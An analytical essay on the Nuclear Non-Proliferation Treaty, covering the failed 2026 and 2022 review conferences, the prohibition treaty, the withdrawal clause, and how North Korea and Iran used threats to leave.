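*Unpacking the challenge of consensus at the NPT Review Conference*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), finds that only the 2000 conference reached full consensus without caveats. Other conferences produced outcomes by letting members attach objections, writing the disagreement into the text, splitting the result into separate decisions, or letting the president take responsibility for the contentious part. One scholar called the 1985 result a "bogus consensus". The 2000 agreement did not last either, since several nuclear-weapon states disowned its 13 steps at the next conference.

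A text with caveats may still be better than none. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) notes that in 1985 nuclear arsenals were near their peak and Israel had recently destroyed an inspected reactor in Iraq. The United States and the Soviet Union still worked together to get a document, because both wanted the treaty to look strong. Their successors have been less willing to do so.

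### The 2026 conference

The conference opened in New York in late April 2026, two months after the United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran for the second time in less than a year. On the first day the American delegation objected at length to Iran becoming one of 34 vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial post.

The president, Vietnam's UN ambassador Do Hung Viet, tried to avoid the failures of 2015 and 2022 by producing a short text early, and he circulated a 13-page "zero draft" on 6 May. Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) reports that by most accounts it was a good basis for agreement. But Iran objected strongly to being named over its safeguards obligations, and the United States objected to the draft's "grave concerns" about attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities.

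In the last week Viet asked for comments on a revised draft in order, and members spent two full sessions on the preamble without finishing it. Going through a text in order works badly for this kind of bargaining, because a government that cares mainly about paragraph 40 has no reason to give way on paragraph 4 until it knows what it will get. Viet circulated another version on 21 May and a final eight-page version at midnight, with one day left.

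| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final draft |
|---|---|---|
| American and Russian arsenals | Regret that the New START treaty had expired, and a call to negotiate a successor | A call for "constructive dialogue" that could help future arms control talks |
| Nuclear weapons stationed in allied countries | Concern about any new arrangements | No mention |
| New and larger arsenals | Criticism | No mention |
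| Human control over nuclear weapons | A call to maintain it | No mention |
| North Korea | Support for removing nuclear weapons from the Korean Peninsula | No mention |
| Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant | The IAEA's five safety principles for the plant | General wording on attacks against nuclear facilities |
| Iran | Passages on its safeguards failures and on the attacks against it | One disputed paragraph, with no mention of the attacks |
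| Nuclear-weapon states' reports on their own conduct | Open discussion in every review cycle | A "private plenary" in the next cycle only |
| Test ban treaty | Support for bringing it into force | The same aim, despite American objections |

Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove commitments to specific disarmament steps. The passages on North Korea and Zaporizhzhia were apparently removed because of Russia, and their removal upset Japan, South Korea and several European states. The passage on the test ban survived because a very large majority defended it. So a majority could sometimes protect a paragraph against one nuclear-weapon state, but was much less successful when all five wanted it removed.

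The paragraph on Iran was the only one still in brackets, which usually means that members have not agreed on the wording. It called for a return to compliance with safeguards and ended by stating that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on criticizing Iran by name. Iran refused this and complained that the text no longer condemned the attacks.

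The sentence would have changed very little legally, since Article II already forbids Iran to acquire nuclear weapons, though "never" goes slightly further because the treaty lets members withdraw. The quarrel was mostly about which country would be accused in a joint document. The United States wanted Iran named as a violator, whereas Iran saw itself as a non-nuclear state that two nuclear-armed states had bombed. A text could have recorded both complaints, as the zero draft roughly had, but neither government would accept the complaint against itself.

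When the members gathered again at about five in the afternoon, Viet had to decide whether to put a text forward. If he kept the sentence about Iran, Iran would have to block the text. If he removed the sentence, the United States would probably have to block it. His choice of text would therefore have determined which state was blamed for the failure. He announced that there was no agreement and put nothing forward, later explaining that he had wanted to stay neutral.

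This was probably fair to both governments, but it removed the main penalty for obstruction. Neither had to object to a text, and CIRGOM, a research centre at Université Laval in Canada, concluded that nobody could identify any one state as the blocker. The American delegate said that his country had been ready to join the consensus and that Iran had held the members "hostage". Iran's delegate replied by accusing its attackers of misusing the conference to distort reality.

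The United States then proposed adopting the seven paragraphs on strengthening the review process as a separate decision. Japan supported the proposal, which resembled the method that had worked in 1995. China and Russia rejected it, and China argued that members could not pick parts out of a package. The members did agree on procedural matters, including holding the next conference in 2031.

The dispute over Iran may have received more blame for the draft's failure than it deserves. Elbahtimy thinks that several other disagreements could have prevented its adoption, and that many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer cared much whether it passed. By the last night, the draft required so little of the nuclear-weapon states that the others had little reason to fight for it.

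### Russia's objection in 2022

The previous conference took place a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine and occupied the Zaporizhzhia plant. Most members wanted a strong condemnation and a demand that control return to Ukraine, but they accepted a much weaker final draft. According to CSIS's *How Does the Worsening Security Environment Impact Nuclear Disarmament?*, the draft expressed concern about the plant's safety without naming Russia. Russia still objected, reportedly to five paragraphs, which it called political. More than 40 states then made statements of protest.

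In 2022 Russia was the only member to block the final document, and it did so openly, even though the others had already removed its name to win its agreement. In 2026 the United States would not let the members remove Iran's name, and the conference president spared both countries from having to object. The protests of 2022 had not discouraged Russia, and because it had blocked that year's document over Zaporizhzhia, the other members now had good reason to believe its objections. The paragraph on the plant's safety principles disappeared in 2026 without Russia having to block anything.

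Russia was not the only problem in 2022, though. The Ploughshares Monitor's *2022 NPT Review Conference fails to deliver* (2022) argues that deep rifts divided the members from the start. The non-nuclear states also gave up a lot to save the conference. They may value an agreed document more than the nuclear-weapon states do, or they may care less about disarmament than their speeches suggest. The first explanation fits the bargaining better, because the side that needs the document has to make the concessions.

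Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional issues, even if they cannot ignore them. This is sensible advice for a conference president, but it will be hard to follow. Governments join or resist the treaty largely because of their neighbours, so regional wars are much of what they most want to discuss.

### Are members' positions drifting apart?

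The repeated failure of review conferences suggests that the nuclear-weapon states and the other members are moving further apart. In *Is the NPT unraveling?* (*Journal of Peace Research*), Barnum and Lo (2020) tested this using the statements that members make at the conferences. They estimated each statement's position with Wordfish, which political scientists use to place parties on a scale based on the words in their manifestos.

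Wordfish assumes that the number of times state i uses word j follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts, with mean

λ = exp(α_i + ψ_j + β_j θ_i).

Here α_i allows for the length of the statement and ψ_j for how common the word is. The state's position is θ_i, and β_j measures how strongly the word separates one end of the scale from the other. If "elimination" has a β of 0.4, a state at +1 will use it about 2.2 times as often as a state at −1 in statements of equal length, because exp(0.4 × 2) ≈ 2.2. The computer estimates the values for all the words and states together. Barnum and Lo then interpret the scale as running from an emphasis on non-proliferation to an emphasis on disarmament.

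The study found little evidence that the nuclear-weapon states and the others were growing further apart. This is useful evidence against the idea that the treaty was steadily unravelling. But the study measures change, so its finding is consistent with a gap that was always wide, and it came out before the conferences of 2022 and 2026. Diplomats also repeat themselves, as they did at the 2025 preparatory meeting, where delegates read out statements that everyone already knew. A government can keep giving the same speech long after it has lost patience. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, yet this method did not show much of a change.

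### The conference as a ritual

A more recent interpretation draws on anthropology and treats the review process as a ritual, which people turn to when they cannot see how their actions would bring about the result they want. In one experiment, children watched someone handle objects in an elaborate way. They copied the steps more faithfully when the objects ended up where they had started than when the person put them away in a box. On this interpretation, NPT members likewise go through the steps of disarmament diplomacy while the weapons remain in place.

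The argument rests on a reading of the treaty, past final documents and joint statements by the nuclear-weapon states, and it identifies four features of the review. The review offers an answer to nuclear war, a danger that nobody fully controls. It relies on expert diplomats and their procedures. It identifies wrongdoers, such as states that break their safeguards agreements. And it makes an unequal order seem natural, with five states as guardians of stability that the others must not disturb. Non-nuclear states get a place to complain, which releases some pressure without changing who has the weapons.

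When a review conference fails, governments usually call for a better review process, as they did in 2025 and 2026, but few question whether such reviews can produce disarmament.

The weakness is that success and failure both seem to confirm the theory. If the ritual protects the nuclear-weapon states, they should want to preserve it, yet in 2026 the American delegate said that the members might have witnessed the end of the process's "relevancy". Non-nuclear states also have an ordinary reason to attend, since the treaty restrains their neighbours. The theory does allow for members to disrupt the ritual from inside, and its main example is a phrase in the 2010 final document about the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of nuclear weapons.

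### The treaty that bans the weapons

Governments and campaigners built on that phrase with conferences on what nuclear explosions do to people. These led to the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which took effect in January 2021. It bans members from making, testing, having, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and from letting others station them on their territory. The United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* adds that members must help victims of nuclear use and testing. The same prohibitions apply to every member, so none may keep the weapons.

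Supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons did not need consensus to adopt it. They adopted the text by 122 votes to one, with one abstention. The Netherlands, whose parliament had told the government to take part, cast the only vote against. At an NPT review conference, where documents are by custom adopted by consensus, that one objection would normally have been enough to block the text.

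The treaty had 75 members in December 2026, and another 26 states had signed but not ratified it, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. It had 73 members in early 2025, so growth has slowed to roughly one state a year. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from its first review conference, which ended in December 2026, although 46 other states came as observers. Without the nuclear-armed states, which the text criticises, the members could reach consensus much more easily. They agreed to match victims of nuclear tests with offers of help and, as ABC Color's *Los países del tratado antinuclear ofrecen diálogo a las potencias* (2026) reports, to keep seeking talks with the nuclear-armed states.

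The five nuclear-weapon states have refused to join the TPNW. In 2018 they jointly declared that the ban contradicts and risks undermining the NPT. Opponents also argue that it does nothing about the dangers that lead states to rely on nuclear weapons. An ally under American protection would have to give up the nuclear part of that protection to join. TPNW members reply that the two treaties complement each other, and they repeated this at their review conference, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese ambassador who had presided over the NPT conference in May, pressed there for wider membership.

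Supporters expect the ban to work slowly, by making nuclear weapons shameful. To see how far this kind of pressure reaches, *Why do states commit to the Treaty* scored 197 states by whether they had voted for the ban, signed it or ratified it, and compared this with how many of their regional neighbours had signed up. States were more likely to commit when their neighbours had, but only if they had already made promises against nuclear weapons and did not depend on those weapons for security, so the ban has mostly attracted states that had little to give up.

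Melissa Parke, who leads ICAN, the main campaign for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, sees an effect on the nuclear powers. Around the time of the review conference, Britain opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests, and France widened compensation for victims of its own. The timing suggests a link, but both steps concern past tests, and neither reduces an arsenal. The ban has also provided only modest leverage inside the NPT. The final draft of 2026 mentioned it, but the nuclear-weapon states still removed most of the disarmament language they disliked.

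### Do failed conferences matter?

Those who think a review conference's failure to agree on a text hardly matters can point out that the treaty has survived such failures for most of its history. Inspections continue whether or not diplomats agree. Members failed to agree in 1990 and made the treaty permanent at the next conference. NTI's *Three Strikes* (2026) compares the reviews with the yearly UN climate summits, which often end in weak agreements but keep governments talking and reporting. However, NTI does not think the failures are harmless, and sees them as evidence of a growing sense that the bargain is one-sided.

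Elbahtimy calls the reassuring view "self-soothing" and argues that treaties get their strength from governments' continued acceptance of them as well as from their legal text. Viet called a third failure "disastrous". BASIC, a British think tank, warns more specifically that members are starting to treat the treaty's duties as separable, so that each can insist on the ones it likes. Interest also appears to be declining. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* reports that delegations in 2026 were smaller and less senior than usual, and that only four countries sent a minister to open their case.

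Attendance is a poor measure of the treaty's authority. Governments may send fewer people because they think the meeting is pointless, while valuing the treaty as much as before. The behaviour of non-nuclear members between conferences would be better evidence. If failed conferences weaken the treaty's authority, these members should become slower to accept new inspections, less willing to support action against a state that cheats, and more likely to cite broken disarmament promises as their reason. These changes should also appear in countries far from any war, since a country with a newly dangerous neighbour might act the same way even after a successful conference.

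So far there is little sign of this. Guinea and Somalia brought new inspection agreements into force despite the failed review conferences of 2015 and 2022. In South Korea, the arguments for a bomb are mostly about North Korea and whether Washington would keep its promises. It is too early to judge the effect of the third failure. A vote on punishing a violator would be the most revealing test, because a government that feels cheated over disarmament could withhold its support without breaking any promise of its own.

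## How threats to withdraw work

A dissatisfied member of the NPT can complain at a review conference, block the conference's final text, or threaten to leave the treaty. Any member can withdraw on three months' notice, but North Korea is the only one that has announced its withdrawal, and it first used the announcement to bargain. Iran spent most of 2026 discussing withdrawal in public without giving notice.

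### The terms of withdrawal

Article X.1 allows a member to leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have endangered its "supreme interests". It must give every other member and the UN Security Council three months' notice and state what the events were.

The drafters took most of the NPT's withdrawal clause from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Nielsen and Simpson (2004), in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*, identify two additions, which require a withdrawing state to notify the Security Council and to state its reasons. Brazil objected to notifying the Council because some Council members might not belong to the treaty, and Romania objected to the statement because it thought a government's reasons were its own business, but the superpowers kept both requirements.

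The Soviet Union wanted no withdrawal clause. It held that a sovereign state can leave any treaty and feared that a clause might suggest otherwise. The Americans insisted on one, saying the Senate would not approve the treaty without it. The clause also suited West Germany and Italy, which worried that NATO might break up. Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, named the end of NATO and the outbreak of war as events that could justify leaving.

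Burma wanted to add a failure to disarm in good faith to the grounds for withdrawal, and Nigeria wanted to add the frustration of the treaty's aims. Neither proposal made it into the text, but Article X.1 lets each state judge for itself whether it has grounds to leave, so a government could still cite the slow pace of disarmament. Members have complained about disarmament since 1968, but so far none has withdrawn over it.

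Lawyers disagree about what the Security Council can do when a state gives notice of withdrawal. Nielsen and Simpson conclude that it may judge the grounds but not veto the withdrawal. In *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT* (2005), Bunn and Rhinelander argue that the Council can delay or stop a withdrawal that threatens international peace. They point out that when Brazil questioned the notice requirement in 1968, the Soviet delegate defended it by citing the Council's responsibility for peace and security.

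These positions are closer than they look, because Nielsen and Simpson are mainly interpreting the treaty, while Bunn and Rhinelander rely on the Council's powers under the UN Charter. In practice, any of the Council's five permanent members can block action, and those five are also the five nuclear-weapon states. A government that wants to leave therefore needs the support of only one of them.

### Leaving after a violation

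A state could join the NPT, obtain nuclear technology, break the rules in secret and leave when inspectors caught it. Its safeguards agreement would then lapse, because such agreements stay in force only while the state belongs to the treaty, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*.

After North Korea left, several governments tried to close this gap. Germany proposed in 2004 that a state should lose its right to withdraw if it "is or is alleged to be" in breach. France proposed that a state that withdrew should have to stop using any nuclear material, plants or technology it had acquired as a member. Others suggested that a state should have to prove full compliance before withdrawing.

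The German wording was too broad, because if an allegation were enough, any hostile government could keep a member in the treaty by accusing it. The French proposal was fairer, since exporters had supplied the goods it covered on the understanding that inspectors would monitor them. But it would affect only states that depended on imports. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer 1997), an excerpt from the agency's official history, reports that North Korea had built, or was building, its three most worrying reactors itself.

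NPT members adopted none of these proposals, but the Security Council took up some of them in Resolution 1887 of 24 September 2009 (UN Security Council, 2009). The Council promised to address any notice of withdrawal "without delay" and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. It also encouraged exporters to demand a right to take back nuclear goods if the buyer left the treaty, and urged them to require that inspections of those goods continue if the buyer ended its safeguards agreement.

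The promise to respond quickly may have little effect, because any permanent member of the Security Council can still block the response. Christopher Ford, a former American official who worked on non-proliferation, calls the resolution non-binding and says it is the only action governments have taken on any of the proposals. He adds that the treaty's members have never clearly agreed on whether North Korea left. At their meetings, officials kept its name plate behind the chair's desk.

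### Exit, voice and the value of a threat

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people whose organisation is failing them can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Their complaints carry more weight if they could leave, but if leaving is too easy, those who care most may go first, leaving few to press for improvement.

The legal scholar Laurence Helfer applied similar reasoning to treaties in *Exiting Treaties* (2005). A withdrawal clause acts as insurance, so it can persuade wary governments to join, as it may have done with Italy and West Germany. It also lets members press for better terms. But if the clause is too generous, governments can leave as soon as an obligation becomes burdensome.

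A state should leave when

O − P > M,

where O is what it gains from being outside, including the freedom to build a weapon, P is the punishment it expects, and M is what membership is worth to it.

Suppose that being outside the treaty is worth 6 to a state, the punishment for leaving reduces that by 4, and membership is worth 3. Leaving yields 2, so the state stays, and if the other members know these figures they can ignore any threat it makes to withdraw. Now suppose a supplier cuts off the state's fuel, which lowers the value of membership to 1. The state will leave unless the other members add at least 1 to the value of membership or to the punishment.

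The other members also have to consider how much they would lose if the state left. If it is close to a bomb and its neighbours might copy it, they might lose 10, and they should be willing to concede anything worth less than that to keep it in the treaty. If it has no reactors and no enemies, they might lose 0.5, and they would not concede even 1 to keep it. Most NPT members are in this second position, so threatening to leave would get them very little, and the members with the most to gain from a threat are the ones that others trust least.

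The other members usually can't tell whether membership is worth 3 or 1 to the state making the threat. If they think there is a 30 per cent chance that it is worth 1, they lose 3 on average by ignoring the threat, so giving up 2 in a concession is worthwhile. A bluffing state would get that concession too. If it bluffs repeatedly and their estimate falls to 10 per cent, they lose only 1 on average by ignoring the threat, and they should refuse the concession.

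The example leaves out the other members. If they see a threat succeed, some may make threats of their own, so the expected cost of a concession is higher than the sum paid.

### North Korea's notice of 1993

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union made this a condition for supplying power reactors. The Soviet Union never supplied them, and North Korea delayed its safeguards agreement until April 1992, nearly five years after the deadline.

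In its first declaration, in May 1992, North Korea listed a working reactor, two larger ones under construction and a "radiochemical laboratory" that was really a reprocessing plant. It also showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990. The IAEA's chemical analysis showed that it had done so several times. American satellite images then revealed two structures that North Korea had disguised by planting trees. They were of a kind that normally holds nuclear waste, and any waste there could have helped show how much plutonium the country had made.

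North Korea refused to let inspectors in, saying the buildings were military. In February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, demanded a special inspection, and the agency's Board of Governors supported him. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April. On 11 May the Council voted only "to invite" North Korea to meet its obligations, with China and Pakistan abstaining. Bunn and Rhinelander explain that China would not promise to let a stronger resolution through, apparently because it wanted the United States to negotiate. North Korea could therefore expect little punishment from the Council.

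On 11 June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea agreed with the United States to "suspend" it and to accept ordinary inspection of the seven sites it had declared. In return it got direct talks with Washington and a joint statement, which it later described as an American commitment to stop nuclear threats and give up hostility. It also avoided the special inspection that the Board had insisted on.

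### The Agreed Framework

North Korea went on obstructing inspectors. In May 1994 it hurriedly removed the fuel from its working reactor in a way that made the reactor's history almost impossible to reconstruct. When the IAEA's Board cut off technical aid in June, North Korea left the agency. The United States proposed sanctions, and North Korea repeated that sanctions would mean war. Bunn and Rhinelander write that the US defence secretary concluded during the crisis that force was necessary.

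Former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang on 17 June and came back with an offer. Talks followed, and the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea would stay in the NPT, freeze its reactors and reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring, and eventually dismantle them. A consortium led by the United States would build North Korea two modern power reactors for about $4 billion, more than half of it paid by South Korea, and supply heavy fuel oil in the meantime. The United States would also give assurances that it would not threaten or attack North Korea with nuclear weapons.

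North Korea did not have to open the two suspect sites until a large part of the reactor project was complete, a delay of at least five years. American critics objected that the deal rewarded North Korea for stopping something it should never have started, and that others would copy North Korea. Fischer thought the deal was worth these drawbacks if it had ended a weapons programme and prevented the spread of nuclear weapons in north-east Asia.

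The freeze was worth a lot to the other members. The smaller of the two unfinished reactors was due in 1995 and, by Fischer's account, could have made enough plutonium for five to ten warheads a year. If it had opened on time and run from 1996 until the freeze ended in 2002, it could have made enough for at least 35. North Korea might well have missed that schedule, but the other side also paid much less than $4 billion, because North Korea never received the two modern reactors.

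North Korea got talks with the United States by giving notice of withdrawal, but it was promised reactors because of its plutonium. A 2003 report by RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, described the events of 1993 and 1994 as a cycle of threats that ended in concessions on energy, which gives the threat of withdrawal too much credit. By October 1994 the notice had been on hold for sixteen months, and Washington's main aim was to stop North Korea separating more plutonium.

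### The exit of 2003

In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium. North Korea later denied having one. The consortium stopped the fuel oil shipments, starting in December. North Korea responded by ending the freeze. It cut the IAEA's seals, disabled the agency's cameras and, on 27 December, ordered the inspectors out.

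On 10 January 2003, North Korea declared an "automatic and immediate effectuation" of its withdrawal from the NPT, according to Atomic Archive's *Text of North Korea’s Statement on NPT Withdrawal*. It argued that it could leave the next day because it had only paused its 1993 notice of withdrawal, with one day left. It also said it had no intention of producing nuclear weapons, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Says It Will Withdraw From Global Nuclear Arms Treaty* (2003).

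North Korea's argument that it did not need to give fresh notice was weak, because Article X.1 gives other governments three months to respond to the particular events a state complains of, and North Korea's complaints in 2003 were partly new. But the missing notice made little difference. A notice given on 10 January would have expired on 10 April, and when the Security Council discussed the case on 9 April, it only expressed "concern".

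The IAEA notes that neither the members, nor the UN Security Council, nor the three governments that keep the treaty's official records have issued an agreed statement on whether North Korea left. In 2009 the Council demanded that North Korea "retract its announcement of withdrawal" and return to the treaty (*Full Text of UN Resolution 1874*). The demand to return implies that North Korea had left, but the demand to retract suggests that the announcement had not settled the matter. Members may prefer the ambiguity, because Article II no longer binds North Korea if it has left, and the treaty has a member that tests nuclear weapons if it has not.

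Bunn and Rhinelander think that Kim Jong Il, North Korea's leader, concluded that talks were bringing too little to justify staying in the treaty. Membership was also about to require more of North Korea. Under the Agreed Framework, it had to comply fully with safeguards before it could receive the key parts of the first reactor, then due in mid-2005. The IAEA had calculated that it would need three to four years to check North Korea's original declaration, so the work should have started by mid-2002. North Korea refused even to discuss it. By the end of 2002 North Korea had lost the oil, and to get the reactors it would soon have to open the sites it had been hiding for ten years.

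| Date | What North Korea did | What it obtained | What it accepted or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to June 1993 | Gave notice, then suspended it with a day left | Direct talks and a joint statement with the United States; no special inspection | Ordinary inspection of seven declared sites |
| May to October 1994 | Emptied its reactor, left the IAEA and warned of war | Fuel oil, a promise of two reactors, security assurances, and years of delay before inspection of the hidden sites | A monitored freeze on plutonium production |
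| December 2002 to January 2003 | Expelled inspectors and declared that it had left the NPT | Freedom from inspection, with no penalty from the Security Council | The fuel oil and, in the end, the reactors |
| October 2006 | Tested a nuclear device | A demonstrated weapon | UN sanctions, five days later |

The Council imposed sanctions on North Korea for the test, not for the withdrawal. In September 2005, after the withdrawal but before the test, North Korea had promised in talks with five other governments to give up its nuclear programme in exchange for aid and security guarantees. It shut down its main reactor in 2007, but in April 2009 it ended all cooperation with inspectors, and it carried out another nuclear test that year.

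North Korea got more from other governments by threatening to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty than by leaving it. Once it had left, it could no longer offer to stay, and its later bargaining relied on its nuclear weapons.

### Iran up to the attacks of 2025

Iran has belonged to the NPT since 1970. The IAEA's Board first found it in breach of its safeguards agreement in 2005, after it had hidden nuclear work for many years, and reported it to the Security Council in 2006. The Council imposed sanctions, and in a 2015 deal Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent in return for sanctions relief. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran then began to break the deal's limits, and its officials started hinting at leaving the NPT.

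By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to the IAEA figures in the Hindustan Times article *UN nuclear watchdog board 'reports' Iran to the UN Security Council*. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs at the agency's rough figure of 25 kg each. Iran had done about 98 per cent of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade. It denies that it wants a bomb.

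On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, over its long-standing failure to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026), and the United States joined in. The attacks hit Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Later that month Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a new law and complained that the agency had failed to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

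UN sanctions on Iran came back into force in September 2025 after Britain, France and Germany used a procedure from the 2015 nuclear deal that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Russia and China rejected the move as invalid.

### The threats of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Four weeks later a group of Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the NPT. It would also repeal the law that carried out the 2015 deal and support new agreements with friendly countries on peaceful nuclear technology, according to a post by one of the lawmakers, Malek Shariati, cited in Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*. Ebrahim Rezaei, the spokesman for parliament's national security committee, said that the treaty had "brought us no benefit" and asked why the West should be surprised,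 when the United States had itself left more than 60 international organisations and conventions.

The bill had no immediate prospect of passing. Parliament had not met since the strikes began, according to Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026).

On 9 September the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, by 23 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight states abstaining. The talk of withdrawal had evidently not deterred the majority. But the referral was unlikely to frighten Iran, because Russia and China could veto any new sanctions. Ali Vaez, of the International Crisis Group, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Gulf News' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*.

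Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, replied that any "non-compliance" was the result of the attacks. That explains part of the case, since a government at war has reason to keep foreign inspectors away from sites its enemies are bombing. But the Board had found Iran in breach the day before the first attack, over traces that the agency had long been investigating.

On 20 September, Iranian lawmakers submitted a new bill to withdraw from the NPT, and the speaker, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, had to decide whether parliament would debate it. Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* quotes one supporter, Hossein-Ali Haji Deligani, as saying that staying in the treaty "brings us nothing but losses". Tabnak's *نباید در دام ساخت بمب اتمی بیفتیم* summarises an article by Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian diplomat, which reports that 32 former officials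 called for an immediate exit in September and that Ebrahim Rezaei counted ten withdrawal bills in October.

On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, chair of the national security committee, said parliament was ready to pass a withdrawal law as an emergency measure but needed a decision from the country's top leaders, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Парламент Ирана готов в экстренном порядке принять закон о выходе из договора* (2026). The same day Baghaei said Iran had made no decision to leave.

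The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in Doha on 5 December that membership had not protected Iran's nuclear programme and that Iranians were now debating whether to change their nuclear doctrine. He recalled Khamenei's religious ruling against nuclear weapons. But he also said that Iran was still a member and was not considering withdrawal, according to ABC Color's *Araqchí afirma que "existe un debate" en Irán* (2026). He hoped for a negotiated solution that would let Iran stay in the treaty and use nuclear technology peacefully.

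### Why Iran threatened and stayed

In 2026, Iran had fewer ordinary punishments left to fear than North Korea had in 1993, because UN sanctions were already back and the US navy was blockading the country. If fear of those punishments were all that kept Iran in the treaty, it should have left that year.

One reason for Iran not to withdraw was that it could keep inspectors out while remaining a member. The main practical gain from withdrawal is freedom from inspection, and Iran had already gained much of that in June 2025. If, in the example, the attacks cut the value of membership from 3 to 1 and refusing inspections as a member adds 2 back, membership is worth 3 again, and leaving, which is worth 2, is no longer attractive.

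The loss of access to Iran's most important sites by 2026 also weakened its threat to withdraw. In 1993, the other members stood to lose inspections of North Korea's declared plants if it left. Iran's withdrawal would have taken less from them, though it would still have ended the legal ban on an Iranian bomb and might have led other states to leave. Those losses are serious, but they are harder to value in negotiations than a working camera in a reprocessing plant.

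Araghchi told an Iranian newspaper in November that Russia and China also opposed any change in Iran's nuclear doctrine, according to Naharnet's *Iran says allies China, Russia oppose change in nuclear doctrine* (2026). He was talking about doctrine, not withdrawal, but other governments would probably treat an exit as the first step towards a bomb. Iran depends on Russia's and China's vetoes in the Security Council. Baghaei insisted that Iran consults Moscow and Beijing but decides for itself, though a spokesman would say that whether or not it was true.

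Leaving might also have invited another attack. Mousavian argues that if Iran left the treaty and decided to build weapons, it would be exposed to strikes before it had a working deterrent and would lose valuable legal and diplomatic protection. He calls the treaty's double standards long-standing and serious, and wants the nuclear powers to carry out Article VI, but he thinks leaving is more dangerous than staying. A government could accept that argument while agreeing with every complaint about the bargain.

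Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council (not the parliamentary spokesman Ebrahim Rezaei), said that Iran might leave the treaty if military action against it resumed, according to Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026). A conditional threat like this is meant to prevent an attack, and it stops working once Iran has left. According to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026), the US midterm elections in November also seemed to make a new full-scale attack less likely for the time being.

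Of these reasons, the ability to refuse inspections while staying in the treaty seems the most important, because it would hold even if Russia and China changed their minds. This is an inference, since Iranian officials naturally don't list it.

Iran's threats have won little so far. It wants other governments to accept its right to enrich uranium, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in Doha that the treaty gives countries that right, according to Infobae's *El canciller iraní reconoció que en su país “existe un debate”* (2026). But Guterres can't lift the blockade, and talks to end the fighting had stalled. North Korea's notice had also forced Washington to act by a fixed day, while Iran's bill, still waiting on the speaker's desk, sets no deadline.

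### Attacks on inspected sites

The NPT does not promise that members' nuclear plants won't be attacked. Iranian officials therefore can't point to an article of the treaty that their attackers broke, though they can cite the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. They say states can no longer expect to be safer for staying in the treaty and opening their plants to inspectors. Mehr News Agency's *Iran slams silence towards US attacks on its nuclear sites* reports that in November Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, condemned international bodies for their silence about the strikes and questioned their right to expect commitment from their members.

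The strikes lower the value of membership in a second way. Other governments know where inspected plants are, so after seeing Natanz bombed, a government that fears attack has more reason to build its next plant in secret. This may have happened before in Iraq. Israel destroyed an inspected reactor there in 1981, and Verdier traces Iraq's secret weapons programme partly to that attack. Iraq remained in the treaty while it ran the programme.

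Secrecy is poor protection, however. Israel bombed Syria's reactor at Dair Alzour even though Syria had never declared it. North Korea's survival does not show that leaving the treaty is safe, either. The United States seriously considered attacking North Korea in 1994, when it was still a member and had not tested a weapon, and the prospect of another Korean war was a major reason the attack did not happen.

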